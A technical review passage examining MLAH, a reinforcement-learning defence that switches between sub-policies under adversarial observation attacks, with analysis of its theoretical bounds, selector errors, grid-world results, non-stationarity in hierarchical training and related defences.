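R is the true return. L is a surrogate that estimates the new policy's return as if it visited the same states as the old one. The penalty grows with ε, the largest absolute advantage, and with the square of α, the largest amount of probability that the update moves between actions in any state. If the advantages are exact and each update maximises the right-hand side, the return never falls.

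This guarantee covers only very small policy changes. The surrogate can rise by at most 2αε/(1 − γ), so at a discount of 0.99 the bound can certify an improvement only when α is below about 0.005. Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, and their practical algorithm uses a looser limit. MLAH uses PPO's clipping, which enforces no fixed limit, so the bound motivates MLAH but does not guarantee that its updates improve the policy. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to language-model agents whose networks have been altered, for example by pruning.

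Value bias enters through the advantages. Havens and colleagues assume that the learned value is too low by the same amount δ in every state. Each learned one-step advantage is then too high by (1 − γ)δ, or 0.1 for a bias of 10 and a discount of 0.99. Their Proposition 1 rewrites the bound in terms of the learned quantities. Proposition 2 then says that the agent with separate sub-policies has the higher bound if

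$$\hat\delta_{single}-\hat\delta_{nom}<C\,(V_0-V_1),\qquad C\ge K=\frac{(1-m)(m-n)}{n+(1-m)}\left(1+\frac{4\gamma\alpha^2}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here the hats mark the bias in the overall return, as opposed to the bias in the value of a state.

The inequality on C is reversed. The proof requires the difference on the left to be smaller than K times the gap, which follows only if C is at most K. With m = 0.995, n = 0.005, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, K is about 0.51, so a difference of 80% of the gap would satisfy the stated condition with C = 1 but not the one the proof uses. Setting C equal to K fixes the mistake, which also appears in the NeurIPS version by Havens and colleagues.

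A sign error later in the proof is more serious. One line contains the return bias minus the value bias, and a later line reverses the subtraction, so the conclusion does not follow. With consistent signs, the difference in return bias has to be above a certain limit, whereas Proposition 2 requires it to be below a certain limit.

The conclusion still holds if the bias is the same in every state and the largest advantage is positive. The return then has the same bias, because it is the average value of the starting states. The agent with separate sub-policies has the higher bound, by 4γα²/(1 − γ) (about 0.04 in the example) times the difference between the two value biases. The proof does not cover the case in which the largest advantage is negative, where the same algebra gives the single policy the higher bound. This matters because an unexpected attack tends to produce large negative advantages.

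Even a corrected proof would not show that one agent will earn more reward than the other. The proof starts from one true bound and writes it in two ways, using each agent's biased estimates in turn, so a higher figure means only that one agent has a higher estimate of the bound. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Havens and colleagues complained that the main theoretical result was "barely interpreted".

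### When a wrong value estimate harms the policy

A uniform bias shifts all advantages by the same amount, so it does not change which action looks best. Schulman and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the action values leaves the gradient unchanged. The proof assumes this kind of bias, which would therefore do no harm on average. A bias misleads the policy only if it differs between states, for instance because attacks are more common near the goal.

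The harm also depends on how the agent calculates advantages. According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, errors in the value function do not bias the policy gradient when λ is 1. At lower values of λ they do, and more data will not remove the bias. MLAH's analysis uses λ = 0, the setting most sensitive to these errors.

Separate value networks might also help by reducing noise. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies tasks in which an outside random process affects the results, such as jobs arriving at a pair of servers. Policy-gradient methods compare each return with a baseline, usually the value estimate. A baseline that ignores the arrivals leaves the gradient correct on average but makes it much noisier, because a good decision just before a burst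 of large jobs looks bad. In the server task, a baseline that accounted for the arrivals cut the gradient's variance by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%.

An attack schedule that does not respond to the agent resembles such a process. MLAH's value networks would probably bring a smaller gain than the baseline used by Mao and colleagues, because that baseline received the whole future sequence of arrivals during training, while MLAH has only the selector's estimate of the current condition.

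### What selector errors do to the training data

The largest gap in the analysis is that Havens and colleagues define the two conditions by the selector's own classification, then apply formulas that are valid only if that classification is correct.

The paper does not calculate how a learned selector's errors affect the training data, but the calculation is easy. Suppose that a third of all steps are attacked and that the selector assigns 20% of the steps in each condition to the wrong sub-policy. Of every 150 steps, 100 are clean and 50 are attacked. The nominal sub-policy receives 80 clean steps and 10 attacked ones, so attacked steps make up 11% of its experience, compared with 33% for a single policy. The adversary-aware sub-policy receives 40 attacked steps and 20 clean ones, so a third of its experience comes from the wrong condition.

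The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. Like the single-policy formula, its last column assumes that each value network learns an average of V₀ and V₁ weighted by its own experience.

| Selector error rate | Attacked share of the nominal sub-policy's data | Clean share of the adversary-aware sub-policy's data | Difference between the two value estimates, as a share of V₀ − V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
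| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 3% | 10% | 88% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 30% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

Even a mediocre selector thus keeps most of the attacked data away from the nominal sub-policy, which supports the basic idea behind MLAH. But its errors can easily cause more bias than the paper's formula predicts. With attacks of 5,000 steps separated by 10,000 clean ones, the formula gives a nominal bias of 0.01% of the gap, while a 20% error rate produces a bias of 11%. When attacks are rare, the errors mainly affect the adversary-aware sub-policy instead. If only 5% of steps are attacked, the same error rate leaves the nominal sub-policy with 1% attacked data, but 83% of the adversary-aware sub-policy's data are clean.

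How much a learner gains from cleaner data depends on its algorithm. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can change the rewards and next states in a share ε of the training episodes. It proves that no algorithm can always avoid a loss proportional to ε, even with unlimited data. For one method designed to resist such attacks, the proven upper bound on the loss grows with the fourth root of ε. Cutting the corrupted share from 33% to 11% would lower the unavoidable loss by two thirds but the upper bound by only about a quarter. These results are only a rough guide to MLAH, whose attacker does not change the rewards.

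The last column of the table quantifies how errors can compound in the loop between the selector and the value networks. At an error rate of 20%, the difference between the two value estimates is only 56% of its full size, so the selector has a weaker signal with the same amount of noise.

A simple model of this process assumes that the noise is normally distributed, that the strength of the signal is proportional to the difference between the two value estimates, and that both value networks catch up fully after each round. Attacks again take up a third of the steps, and the selector starts with an error rate of 20%. If it would err on 5% of steps with perfectly separated estimates, its error rate falls to 18%, then 16%, and settles at about 11%. If it would err on 15% of steps even with perfectly separated estimates, its error rate climbs to 28%, 34% and 38%, and eventually approaches 50%,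 which is no better than tossing a coin. The two sub-policies then learn from the same mixture of data, as a single policy would, but each has only half of it. The tipping point between these outcomes is an error rate of about 8% with perfectly separated estimates. Real training is less regular, and Lee and colleagues saw MLAH's selector become unstable and then recover.

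## A grid-world test of MLAH's stability

The run on InvertedPendulum showed that MLAH's learned selector could tell attacked periods from clean ones, but not how reliably. In 2019, Lee and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original system, examined the selector in a simpler setting to learn how the agent copes once it detects an attack and how the frequency of attacks affects it. The selector usually handled long attacks well, but it could lose that ability partway through training.

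### The grid, the reward and the attacks

The environment is the 21-by-21 grid from the mirror example. At each step the agent reads its coordinates and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. The reward for every other step is −1 plus ten times the reduction in the agent's straight-line distance from the goal. In the goal's row, a step towards the goal therefore gives 9 and a step away gives −11.

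The printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward moving away from the goal. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would limit every episode to at most 100, and Lee and colleagues report median rewards above 150. With the sign corrected, an agent that starts in a random cell and takes a shortest route earns about 160 on average. An agent that walks to the wall under a mirror attack and stays there until the episode ends gets about −120. This reward suits MLAH well, because it reveals almost every wrong move immediately.

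The mirror attack reflects the agent's column, its row or both. The other attack adds a fixed bias to one or both coordinates. Lee and colleagues used only biases of more than half the grid's width. With a bias of 11, an agent in column 3 reads 14 and goes left, away from the goal. An agent in column 15 would read 26, which is outside the grid, so a single policy could recognise the attack there from the reading alone, unless the attack caps its readings.

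One sub-policy first trained alone for 40 roll-outs without attacks. A roll-out is a batch of at most 1,000 steps, enough for nearly a hundred efficient episodes, and the agent learned to reach the goal in fewer than ten roll-outs. The selector and both sub-policies then trained together for 450 roll-outs under periodic attack. In the main experiments, the attack interval was 10,000 steps, or about ten roll-outs. An agent with only one policy lost most of its reward whenever an attack was active, while MLAH mostly kept its reward near the normal level across several attacks and random seeds.

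### What the second sub-policy learned

Lee and colleagues plotted MLAH's moves under a mirror attack in a run where the selector was working. The second sub-policy had learned to invert the false reading, going right where the nominal sub-policy would have gone left. This agrees with the result on the smaller grid in the conference version of the MLAH paper.

The mirror attack is reversible because each false position corresponds to exactly one true position. The same holds for a fixed bias without a cap. Random noise has no exact inverse, and if an attacker sent the same reading at every step, the reading would carry no information about the true position. The experiment therefore shows that MLAH can learn to undo a constant, reversible distortion. Lee and colleagues mention attacks tailored to the agent's network as an option for larger environments, but did not test any.

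### How the selector fails and recovers

In some runs the selector stopped choosing correctly after it had learned to cope. The reward then rose and fell with the attack schedule, much as it did for the single-policy agent. Lee and colleagues report that the selector could recover once it had observed enough low-reward transitions. They don't say how often these failures occurred or how long recovery took.

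Recovery is relatively easy in this grid. A failed episode can last the full 100 steps, while a successful one takes about ten, so even a moderate share of failures soon fills a roll-out with bad transitions. After a failure the episode simply restarts, but a robot or vehicle might not survive enough failures to retrain its selector.

The paper doesn't establish why a working selector fails, though joint training is one likely cause. Lee and colleagues leave a more stable selection process to future work.

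### Long attacks and short ones

Lee and colleagues then shortened the interval of a mirror attack from 10,000 steps to 2. They expected the selector to reach a limit, because it needs time to detect each change.

At long intervals, most rewards clustered tightly around a median above 150, close to the 160 of an ideal agent, but many were outliers. Lee and colleagues attribute these to the selector choosing the wrong sub-policy. As the intervals shortened, outliers became rarer and the reward curves had fewer sudden dips. At intervals below about 250 steps, however, the median fell and the rewards varied more.

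Lee and colleagues conclude that MLAH does better when attacks are not too frequent, noting that rewards at long intervals are much higher and less variable if one disregards the outliers. But those outliers are the failures that the defence is supposed to prevent. A designer who can tolerate an occasional bad period would prefer the results at long intervals, while one who has to avoid severe failures might not. The paper doesn't give average rewards that would show which setting lost more overall.

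Lee and colleagues conjecture that the drop at short intervals occurs because the selector can no longer distinguish the two conditions, so both sub-policies train on what looks like a single task instead of each training on its own condition. Havens and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for why a single policy did better when attacks alternated quickly.

At 250 steps, a failure to learn the difference between clean and attacked conditions fits the result better than detection delay alone. Delay alone is an unlikely cause because a selector that took two steps to notice each change would be wrong on less than 1% of steps, and the grid's reward usually reveals a wrong move after one step. The amount of data per update may also matter. With an interval of 10,000 steps, about ten roll-outs in a row contain only one condition, so a sub-policy has time to adapt even if the selector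 chose badly. At 250 steps, every full roll-out mixes several clean and attacked periods, and the agent has to switch correctly within it.

The conjecture would be easy to test. If both sub-policies have learned the same task, they should choose similar actions on the same reading, and the selector's choices should be mostly unrelated to the attack. The paper doesn't plot the sub-policies' actions or the selector's choices for the short intervals.

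Treating both conditions as one task did not make the rewards collapse under a mirror attack, even though a memoryless policy makes no average progress along the mirrored axis when the attack is active half the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the penalty for extra steps is small compared with the reward for reaching the goal.

A rough calculation suggests that an agent can often reach the goal on this grid without detecting the attack at all. If the agent moves left or right at random until it reaches the centre column, where the true and mirrored readings agree, it needs about 73 sideways steps on average and still reaches the goal within the 100-step limit in roughly 70% of episodes. Lee and colleagues warn that a single wrong action could do far more harm in an environment with critical states.

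### Sub-policies that exchange roles

Lee and colleagues arbitrarily labelled the first sub-policy nominal and the second adversarial, then counted how often the selector chose the "wrong" one in a run with a bias attack on both coordinates. The count was high at first and levelled out at zero only after about roll-out 300, whereas with fixed roles and a good selector it would have stayed near zero throughout. The reward still stayed largely normal. The sub-policies had adapted to the conditions in which the selector used them, and they swapped roles when its choices changed.

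Lee and colleagues see this as a second layer of robustness, because the sub-policies can adapt when the selector errs. The schedule made adapting fairly easy, since each attack lasted about ten roll-outs and an untrained policy could learn the clean task in fewer. A normal reward is therefore weak evidence that the selector has learned to assign the sub-policies as intended. The exchange is an anecdotal example from one run, so nobody knows how common it is.

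Pre-training should have made an exchange less likely, since it gives one sub-policy a head start in clean conditions. The paper doesn't state which label the pre-trained sub-policy had, but that sub-policy cannot have kept the nominal role throughout. If its label was nominal, the early mismatches mean the selector often used it during attacks or left clean steps to the other sub-policy. If its label was adversarial, it was handling the attacks after roll-out 300.

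Because the sub-policies can change roles, an engineer cannot inspect the nominal one once and then rely on it. The engineer might test and approve it after pre-training, but MLAH keeps updating the network, and by roll-out 200 that sub-policy may have learned to respond to shifted coordinates. The approval would then no longer be valid, and the engineer could not tell this from the reward. The engineer could regularly test both sub-policies on clean readings to find out which is which, or could freeze the nominal one. Freezing it keeps the inspection valid but gives up part of the adaptability that kept the reward near normal in this run.

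### Later designs with fixed policies

No later study appears to have replicated the grid-world experiments or published a stabilised version of MLAH. Havens and colleagues suggested replacing the selector's PPO with a simpler way to map advantages to sub-policies, but neither paper tests one. Several related systems avoid parts of the problem by holding fixed components that MLAH keeps training.

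Chowdhary, who co-wrote the grid-world study, also worked on Van Stralen, Kim and colleagues' *Evaluating Adaptation Performance of Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper's system plays Capture the Flag with separate sub-policies for attacking, scouting and defending. Each is trained on its own, then frozen while a selector learns to choose between them. During this training, the selector can switch only when its output passes a confidence threshold, so it tends to stay with one sub-policy for longer early on.

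The confidence rule converged more reliably than switching at fixed intervals. After the opponents' speed or strength changed, it also reached a higher final win rate than fixed-interval switching in seven of eight settings. But a single PPO policy that kept learning ended with a higher win rate than the confidence rule in six of the eight. Van Stralen and colleagues attribute this to the frozen sub-policies, which could not adapt to the new opponents. They did not test falsified observations, so their results are only indirect evidence that the confidence rule would help MLAH.

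A statistical test can also determine when to switch policies. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, 2021) presents a method that monitors a stream of data for changes in the environment, then either reuses an earlier policy or creates a new one. The method minimises detection delay and bounds the rate of false alarms, whereas MLAH's learned selector has no such bound. Alegre's method also doesn't fix the number of policies in advance. Lee and colleagues noted that MLAH might need a third sub-policy if an attacker used several distinct strategies in quick succession.

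In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) come closer to what the engineer in the example wants. They leave the original policy untouched and train a detector on safe and unsafe trajectories from simulated attacks. When the detector classifies a state as unsafe, control passes to an auxiliary policy meant to return the system to safety. The original policy never learns from attacked experience, so the two policies' roles cannot drift. The simulated attacks move the system into a different real state instead of falsifying its readings.

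Across 20 controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, the defence succeeded against 82.6% to 100% of attacks, and average returns differed from the original policy's by only about 6%. The defence was less convincing when the attacker searched for new weaknesses in the combined system. For a simulated humanoid, it succeeded against 91.9% of attacks, but a new search found only 23% fewer unsafe states than before. Xiong and colleagues offer no verifiable guarantee of safety, partly because the detector learns only from attacks their search has found.

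A later paper by much of the same team, *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022), cites MLAH as a policy-switching defence but keeps a single policy and repairs the observations it receives. One network flags suspicious readings, another estimates the true reading, and the original policy acts on that estimate. With this defence running and no attack, ten controllers kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward.

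Attacks still reduced performance in many cases, but the defence performed about as well overall as a method that trains a policy against a learning attacker. Its worst result across four attacks was better than that method's on five of the ten controllers. An attacker who knew about the detector and the denoiser lowered the defended reward by at most a further 28%. All the attacks kept the altered readings close to the true ones, so these results don't show whether the denoiser could undo a distortion as large as the mirror attack's.

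## Training a selector and its sub-policies at the same time

Joint training is a likely cause of the selector failures in the grid, and it also causes problems in hierarchical systems that have no attacker. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call the resulting non-stationarity a fundamental challenge for the field.

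In a switching defence, non-stationarity has three sources:

- **The sub-policies change.** The selector learns how much reward each choice brings, and this knowledge goes out of date as the sub-policies learn.
- **The selector changes the data.** When the selector's choices change, so does the mix of clean and attacked steps that each sub-policy learns from.
- **The attacker changes.** An attack can start, stop or take a new form.

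A designer can stop the sub-policies or the selector from learning, but has no such control over the attacker.

### Resetting the selector for each task

*Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies* (MLSH; Frans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) trains a set of sub-policies on a family of related tasks. For each new task, the algorithm resets the selector to random weights but keeps the sub-policies. Only the selector learns during a warm-up period. Both levels then learn together for a limited number of updates before the algorithm draws another task.

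The warm-up matters because the best behaviour for a sub-policy depends on how good the selector is. Frans and colleagues describe a navigation task with two possible destinations and two sub-policies. If the selector chooses at random, both sub-policies do best by heading for the midpoint. If it chooses based on the correct destination, one sub-policy should go to each destination.

For the cases between these extremes, suppose the destinations are at −1 and +1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the correct one. If the selector picks the matching sub-policy with probability p, the best stopping point for the right-hand sub-policy is 2p − 1. That is the midpoint when p is 0.5, halfway from there to the right-hand destination when p is 0.75, and the destination when p is 1. The best stopping point for a sub-policy therefore changes during training as the selector improves.

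Frans and colleagues limited the number of joint updates because the selector's training on the sub-policies' old behaviour becomes less relevant as the sub-policies change. After reaching the limit, they trained a new selector. They also gave the selector a learning rate of 0.01 and the sub-policies one of 0.0003, which lets the selector adapt much faster than the sub-policies change.

In one MLSH experiment, the agent sees two points but isn't told which one gives a reward. As in the mirror attack, the right action depends on a hidden condition. A single shared policy always went to the same point and lost half the expected reward, as did a recurrent network. MLSH learned one sub-policy for each point.

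Without the warm-up, both sub-policies went to the same point at first, and one only gradually shifted to the other point, so the warm-up sped up specialisation in this task but was not essential. How often the selector chose mattered more. It normally chose once every 10 steps, and when it chose at every step, the agent behaved much like the single shared policy. MLAH's selector can also choose at every step.

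A deployed defender cannot copy this schedule directly, because it relies on knowing when the task changes. Lee and colleagues point out that the agent may not know this. Each condition must also last longer than the selector's warm-up. In the two-point task, the warm-up took nine updates with 2,000 steps of experience each, or 18,000 steps, whereas the attacks in MLAH's standard schedule lasted 5,000. Such an attack would end before the new selector was ready, and until then the agent would often choose the wrong sub-policy.

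In simulation, the designer knows when each attack starts and can follow the MLSH schedule. But an MLSH selector adapts to a task by retraining on it, so after deployment the agent would need another way to recognise an attack, such as the advantage estimates that MLAH uses.

### Options that end too soon or never

An option is a sub-policy together with a rule for when it hands control back to the selector. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn the sub-policies, their ending rules and the choice between them from the task's reward alone. The ending rule for option ω gives a probability β that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s′. Training moves the rule's parameters ϑ in the direction

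$$-\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',\omega),\qquad A(s',\omega)=Q(s',\omega)-V(s')$$

Q is the expected return if the agent keeps the option, and V is the expected return if the selector chooses again. When keeping the option is worth less than choosing again, A is negative and the option becomes more likely to end in that state, and when keeping it is worth more, the option becomes less likely to end there.

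Bacon and colleagues found that this rule tends to shorten options over time. If the selector always picks the option with the highest value, V equals the highest Q and A can never be positive. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, note that training can then only raise the probability of ending. Suppose the nominal option is worth 50 in some state and the adversary-aware one 49.9. The difference may be only estimation error, but it still makes the adversary-aware option more likely to end there. If the nominal option's estimate later falls below the other, the nominal option becomes more likely to end too, and nothing reverses the earlier change. Eventually both options end at every step, so the agent chooses again each time and any error in the estimates can trigger a wrong switch.

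In the opposite collapse, a single option runs for the whole episode. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) names both collapses as common failures of option-critic. A shortage of data can cause the second one. Klissarov and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in systems that learn where an option may start. When an option fails from some state, the agent starts it there less often, so the option gets less of the experience it needs to improve. A selector that avoids its weaker sub-policy would deprive it of experience in the same way. The risk is greatest for an adversary-aware sub-policy that starts untrained, because its poor early results could keep the selector from using it.

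#### Switching costs

The usual remedy for options that end too soon is to penalize switching. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage A in the formula. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) derived such a margin from an explicit penalty η for each switch, which replaces A with A + η. With a penalty of 0.2, the adversary-aware option in the example has A + η = −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training makes it more likely to continue.

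Without a switching cost, the probability of ending a sub-policy rose quickly to 100% in the Atari experiments. The table gives final scores for the version that counts only the immediate cost of a switch.

| Switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

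A moderate switching penalty helped in all four games, but raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 lowered every score. Results were more erratic when the agent also accounted for penalties on future switches. On Hero, that version scored 0 with a penalty of 0.005 and 19,745 with a penalty of 0.03. Harb and colleagues explain that the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the state values, so a designer has to tune it for each task.

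A fixed cost is awkward for a defence, which should stay with one sub-policy in steady conditions but switch at once when an attack begins. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, make the cost depend on how much better the current option is than its best alternative:

$$\text{cost}(s,\omega)=\max\Big\{0,\;Q(s,\omega)-\max_{\omega'\neq\omega}Q(s,\omega')\Big\}$$

In the pendulum example used to explain MLAH, the nominal sub-policy's estimate before the attack is 50 and the other sub-policy's is 32, so the penalty for leaving the nominal sub-policy is 18. When the false reading brings both estimates to 30, the penalty drops to zero. The agent learns the penalty by fitting it to the gap between the two estimates. If it chose the penalty to maximise its return, the penalty would always fall to zero.

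Ammoura and colleagues tested the method on Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 episodes, they moved the goal without telling the agent. Over the next ten episodes, the agent succeeded 52% of the time with the method, compared with 18% under a fixed cost and 15% under a cost that falls the longer an option lasts. The size of this early advantage is uncertain because the standard deviations across ten runs were between 27 and 38 percentage points. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the success rates were 97% with the method, 88% under the fixed cost and 89% under the falling cost.

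The method depends on accurate value estimates, and outdated ones can keep the cost of leaving a sub-policy high for some time after a change. An illusory attack, which shows the agent a plausible false history, could exploit this, because the cost of leaving the nominal sub-policy stays high as long as the false observations keep its value estimate high.

#### What extra options contribute

Liu and Jing regard switching costs as stopgaps, because maximising return itself creates the pressure to end options. They prove that if the selector and the ending rule use the same values, the learned rule is equivalent to choosing afresh at every step. If the selector explores and the ending rule does not, the rule can block that exploration. In their worst case, regret (the reward lost compared with the best choice) then grows linearly with time, whereas it grows only logarithmically for an agent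 that chooses afresh at every step.

In Liu and Jing's experiments in a four-room maze, learned ending rules shortened the path to the goal by 12% to 24% with two options but lengthened it by 11% to 37% with eight. The two-option result is more relevant to a defence with two sub-policies. However, in a variant with a fixed penalty per step, where Liu and Jing could calculate performance exactly, they found no clear difference for any number of options.

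They also asked why option-critic improves as it gains options (sub-policies). With its original settings, an option can commit to an action after a single lucky result and then stop learning in that state. In the fixed-cost maze, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states. Adding options did not improve the individual options, but it cut the share of states in which every option was stuck from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. With eight options, the selector became the main source of error, picking a stuck option in 43% of states although a usable one was available.

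Making the sub-policies explore removed most of the need for extra options. In the original version of the maze, exploration reduced the number of steps an agent with a single option needed from 307 to 55. In the fixed-cost version, agents that explored needed 37 steps with one option and 85 with eight, because eight options had to share the same training experience and the selector had more policies to distinguish between.

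Comparing a switching defence with a single policy can therefore mislead. If the single policy has a fault in its training, a second policy can seem useful merely because it compensates for that fault. However, the maze has no hidden condition, so its options don't need to behave in opposite ways, whereas under a mirror attack they would.

### Old experience that no longer fits

Many algorithms need less data because they store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. In a hierarchy, these records go out of date, because the outcome of a high-level choice depends on how the lower level behaved at the time, and the lower level has since changed.

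Nachum and colleagues address this in a system called HIRO. At regular intervals, its upper level sets a goal, such as a change in position, instead of picking from a list of sub-policies. The lower level earns reward for getting close to that goal. Before the upper level learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded goal with whichever of ten candidates makes the recorded actions most likely under the current lower level. The candidates are the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change.

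Suppose a robot on a line was given the goal of moving 8 metres in two steps. Its lower level still performed poorly, so it moved 2 metres and then 1, ending at 3. The lower level has since learned to cover half the remaining distance at each step, so with the same goal it would now move 4 metres and then 2, ending at 6. If the upper level trains on the old record, it will learn the wrong result for a goal of 8.

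To relabel the record, HIRO compares the actions that the current lower level would take along the recorded path with the actions in the record:

| Candidate goal | Current lower level's actions | Recorded actions | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 4, then 3 | 2, then 1 | 8 |
| 3 (distance covered) | 1.5, then 0.5 | 2, then 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2, then 1 | 2, then 1 | 0 |

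The second action in each row starts from the recorded position, 2 metres along, with the rest of the goal distance still to cover. A goal of 4 metres matches the recorded actions exactly, so the corrected record, in which that goal takes the robot 3 metres, accurately describes how the current lower level behaves.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. The best policies it found within 10 million steps succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% in a task that required pushing a block aside, and 66% in one that required pushing a block into a chasm to get across. On a fourth task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs, HIRO scored 3.02.

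They then removed parts of the system and plotted the learning curves, without tabulating final scores. Training without relabelling worked quite well on the easier tasks, but relabelling helped significantly on the two block-pushing tasks. Another variant trained the lower level alone for 2 million steps, froze it, and then trained the upper level. It beat full HIRO at collecting apples but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needed new low-level skills as it reached new areas. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress. An older method with a frozen lower level, SNN4HRL, scored 1.92 at collecting apples and succeeded at most 2% of the time on the other three tasks, though it also differs from HIRO in other ways.

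A selector with two sub-policies could use the same correction by relabelling each old record with the sub-policy that is now more likely to take the recorded actions. This would have helped in the grid-world run in which the sub-policies exchanged roles. The recorded advantages would also need recalculating, because they came from older value networks. MLAH largely avoids the problem of outdated records by using PPO, which discards each batch after learning from it and so generally needs more experience.

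In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) present Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which they developed independently and which relabels more simply. It replaces the goal with the state that the lower level actually reached. In the robot example, the new goal would be 3, even though the current lower level would stop at 2.25 if given that goal. The upper level thus trains as if the lower level were already perfect, which shields it from changes in the lower level's policy and from its random exploration. Levy and colleagues report better results than HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. However, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found HIRO's relabelling more effective in the robot maze, over at least five runs. The two findings may not conflict, because Levy and colleagues compared complete algorithms,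 and theirs includes a second form of relabelling for tasks with rare rewards. Assuming a perfect lower level is risky for a defence, because the selector might hand control to an adversary-aware sub-policy that has not yet learned to cope.

### Which remedy treats which change

Penalties for switching limit how often control passes between sub-policies, but every part of the system can still change. The other remedies address particular sources of change, but each requires something a defender may not have.

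| Remedy | Source of change it treats | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train the selector first, with fixed sub-policies | The selector changes the data | A known condition that lasts through the warm-up |
| Train the sub-policies first, with a fixed selector | The selector changes the data | A fixed rule that already separates clean from attacked steps |
| Relabel old experience | The sub-policies change | Records of low-level actions, and an attack that is still the same |
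| Freeze the sub-policies for good | The sub-policies change | Training attacks that resemble the real one |
| Reset the selector when the task changes | The attacker changes | A reliable signal of the change |

Recent work has mostly refined these remedies. *Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reverses the order used in MLSH by training the lower level first. A fixed rule that spreads a budget evenly over time replaces the upper level until the lower level has almost converged, and then both levels learn together. In a defence, an even rule would be a bad starting point because it would give both sub-policies the same mixture of clean and attacked steps. An oracle selector in simulation would work better.

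Another technique in the survey by Klissarov and colleagues has the same difficulty. It improves all options at once from shared experience, which keeps a neglected option from running short of data, but in a defence it would also train the nominal sub-policy on attacked steps. A more promising direction is the training objective in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), which makes each option depend less on the selector and on the other options. The paper's experiments did not show the collapse to one-step options.

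Relabelling remains in use, although *S3* (2026), a paper on choosing stable subgoals, stresses that it only makes the lower level appear stationary to the upper one. According to *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026), many modern methods train the two levels separately. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a lower level that needs no training, and proves that the upper level then faces a stationary problem, provided that the environment doesn't change. In a defence, the selector's environment includes the attacker, so a change in the attacker's tactics would break that condition.

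Researchers have not yet established in theory when joint training is safe. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the problem as two equations, one for the best values at each level, and each equation contains the other level's policy. Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether their learned cost and value estimates converge together. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that understanding of non-stationarity in hierarchies "remains limited, both theoretically and empirically".

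None of this work involves an attacker who changes tactics on purpose. The closest match is *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025), which adds a detector of statistical changes to option-critic. One standard detector of this type keeps a probability distribution over the time since the last change and updates it with each observation. An MLSH-style defender could use such a detector to decide when to reset its selector, but only after the attack had begun to affect the data. An attacker who changed tactics often enough could trigger each new reset before the previous warm-up finished.

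## A network defender that chooses between two specialists

One way to stop the sub-policies from changing while the selector learns is to finish training them first. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2022) did this for a defender of a simulated computer network. They trained one sub-policy against each of two known attackers, then trained a selector to choose between them. Their team won the first CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge, which ran from August 2021 to February 2022 according to *CAGE Challenge* by TTCP, a defence research partnership of five countries.

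The agent scored almost exactly as well as a version with an oracle selector. But Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), a partly overlapping team, found in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* that the learned selector was very bad at recognising the attacker.

### The network and its scripted attackers

The contest takes place in CybORG, a program that simulates the network of a manufacturing plant. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server, on which production depends. Firewalls stop the user machines from connecting directly to the operational subnet, so an attacker normally has to go through the enterprise servers.

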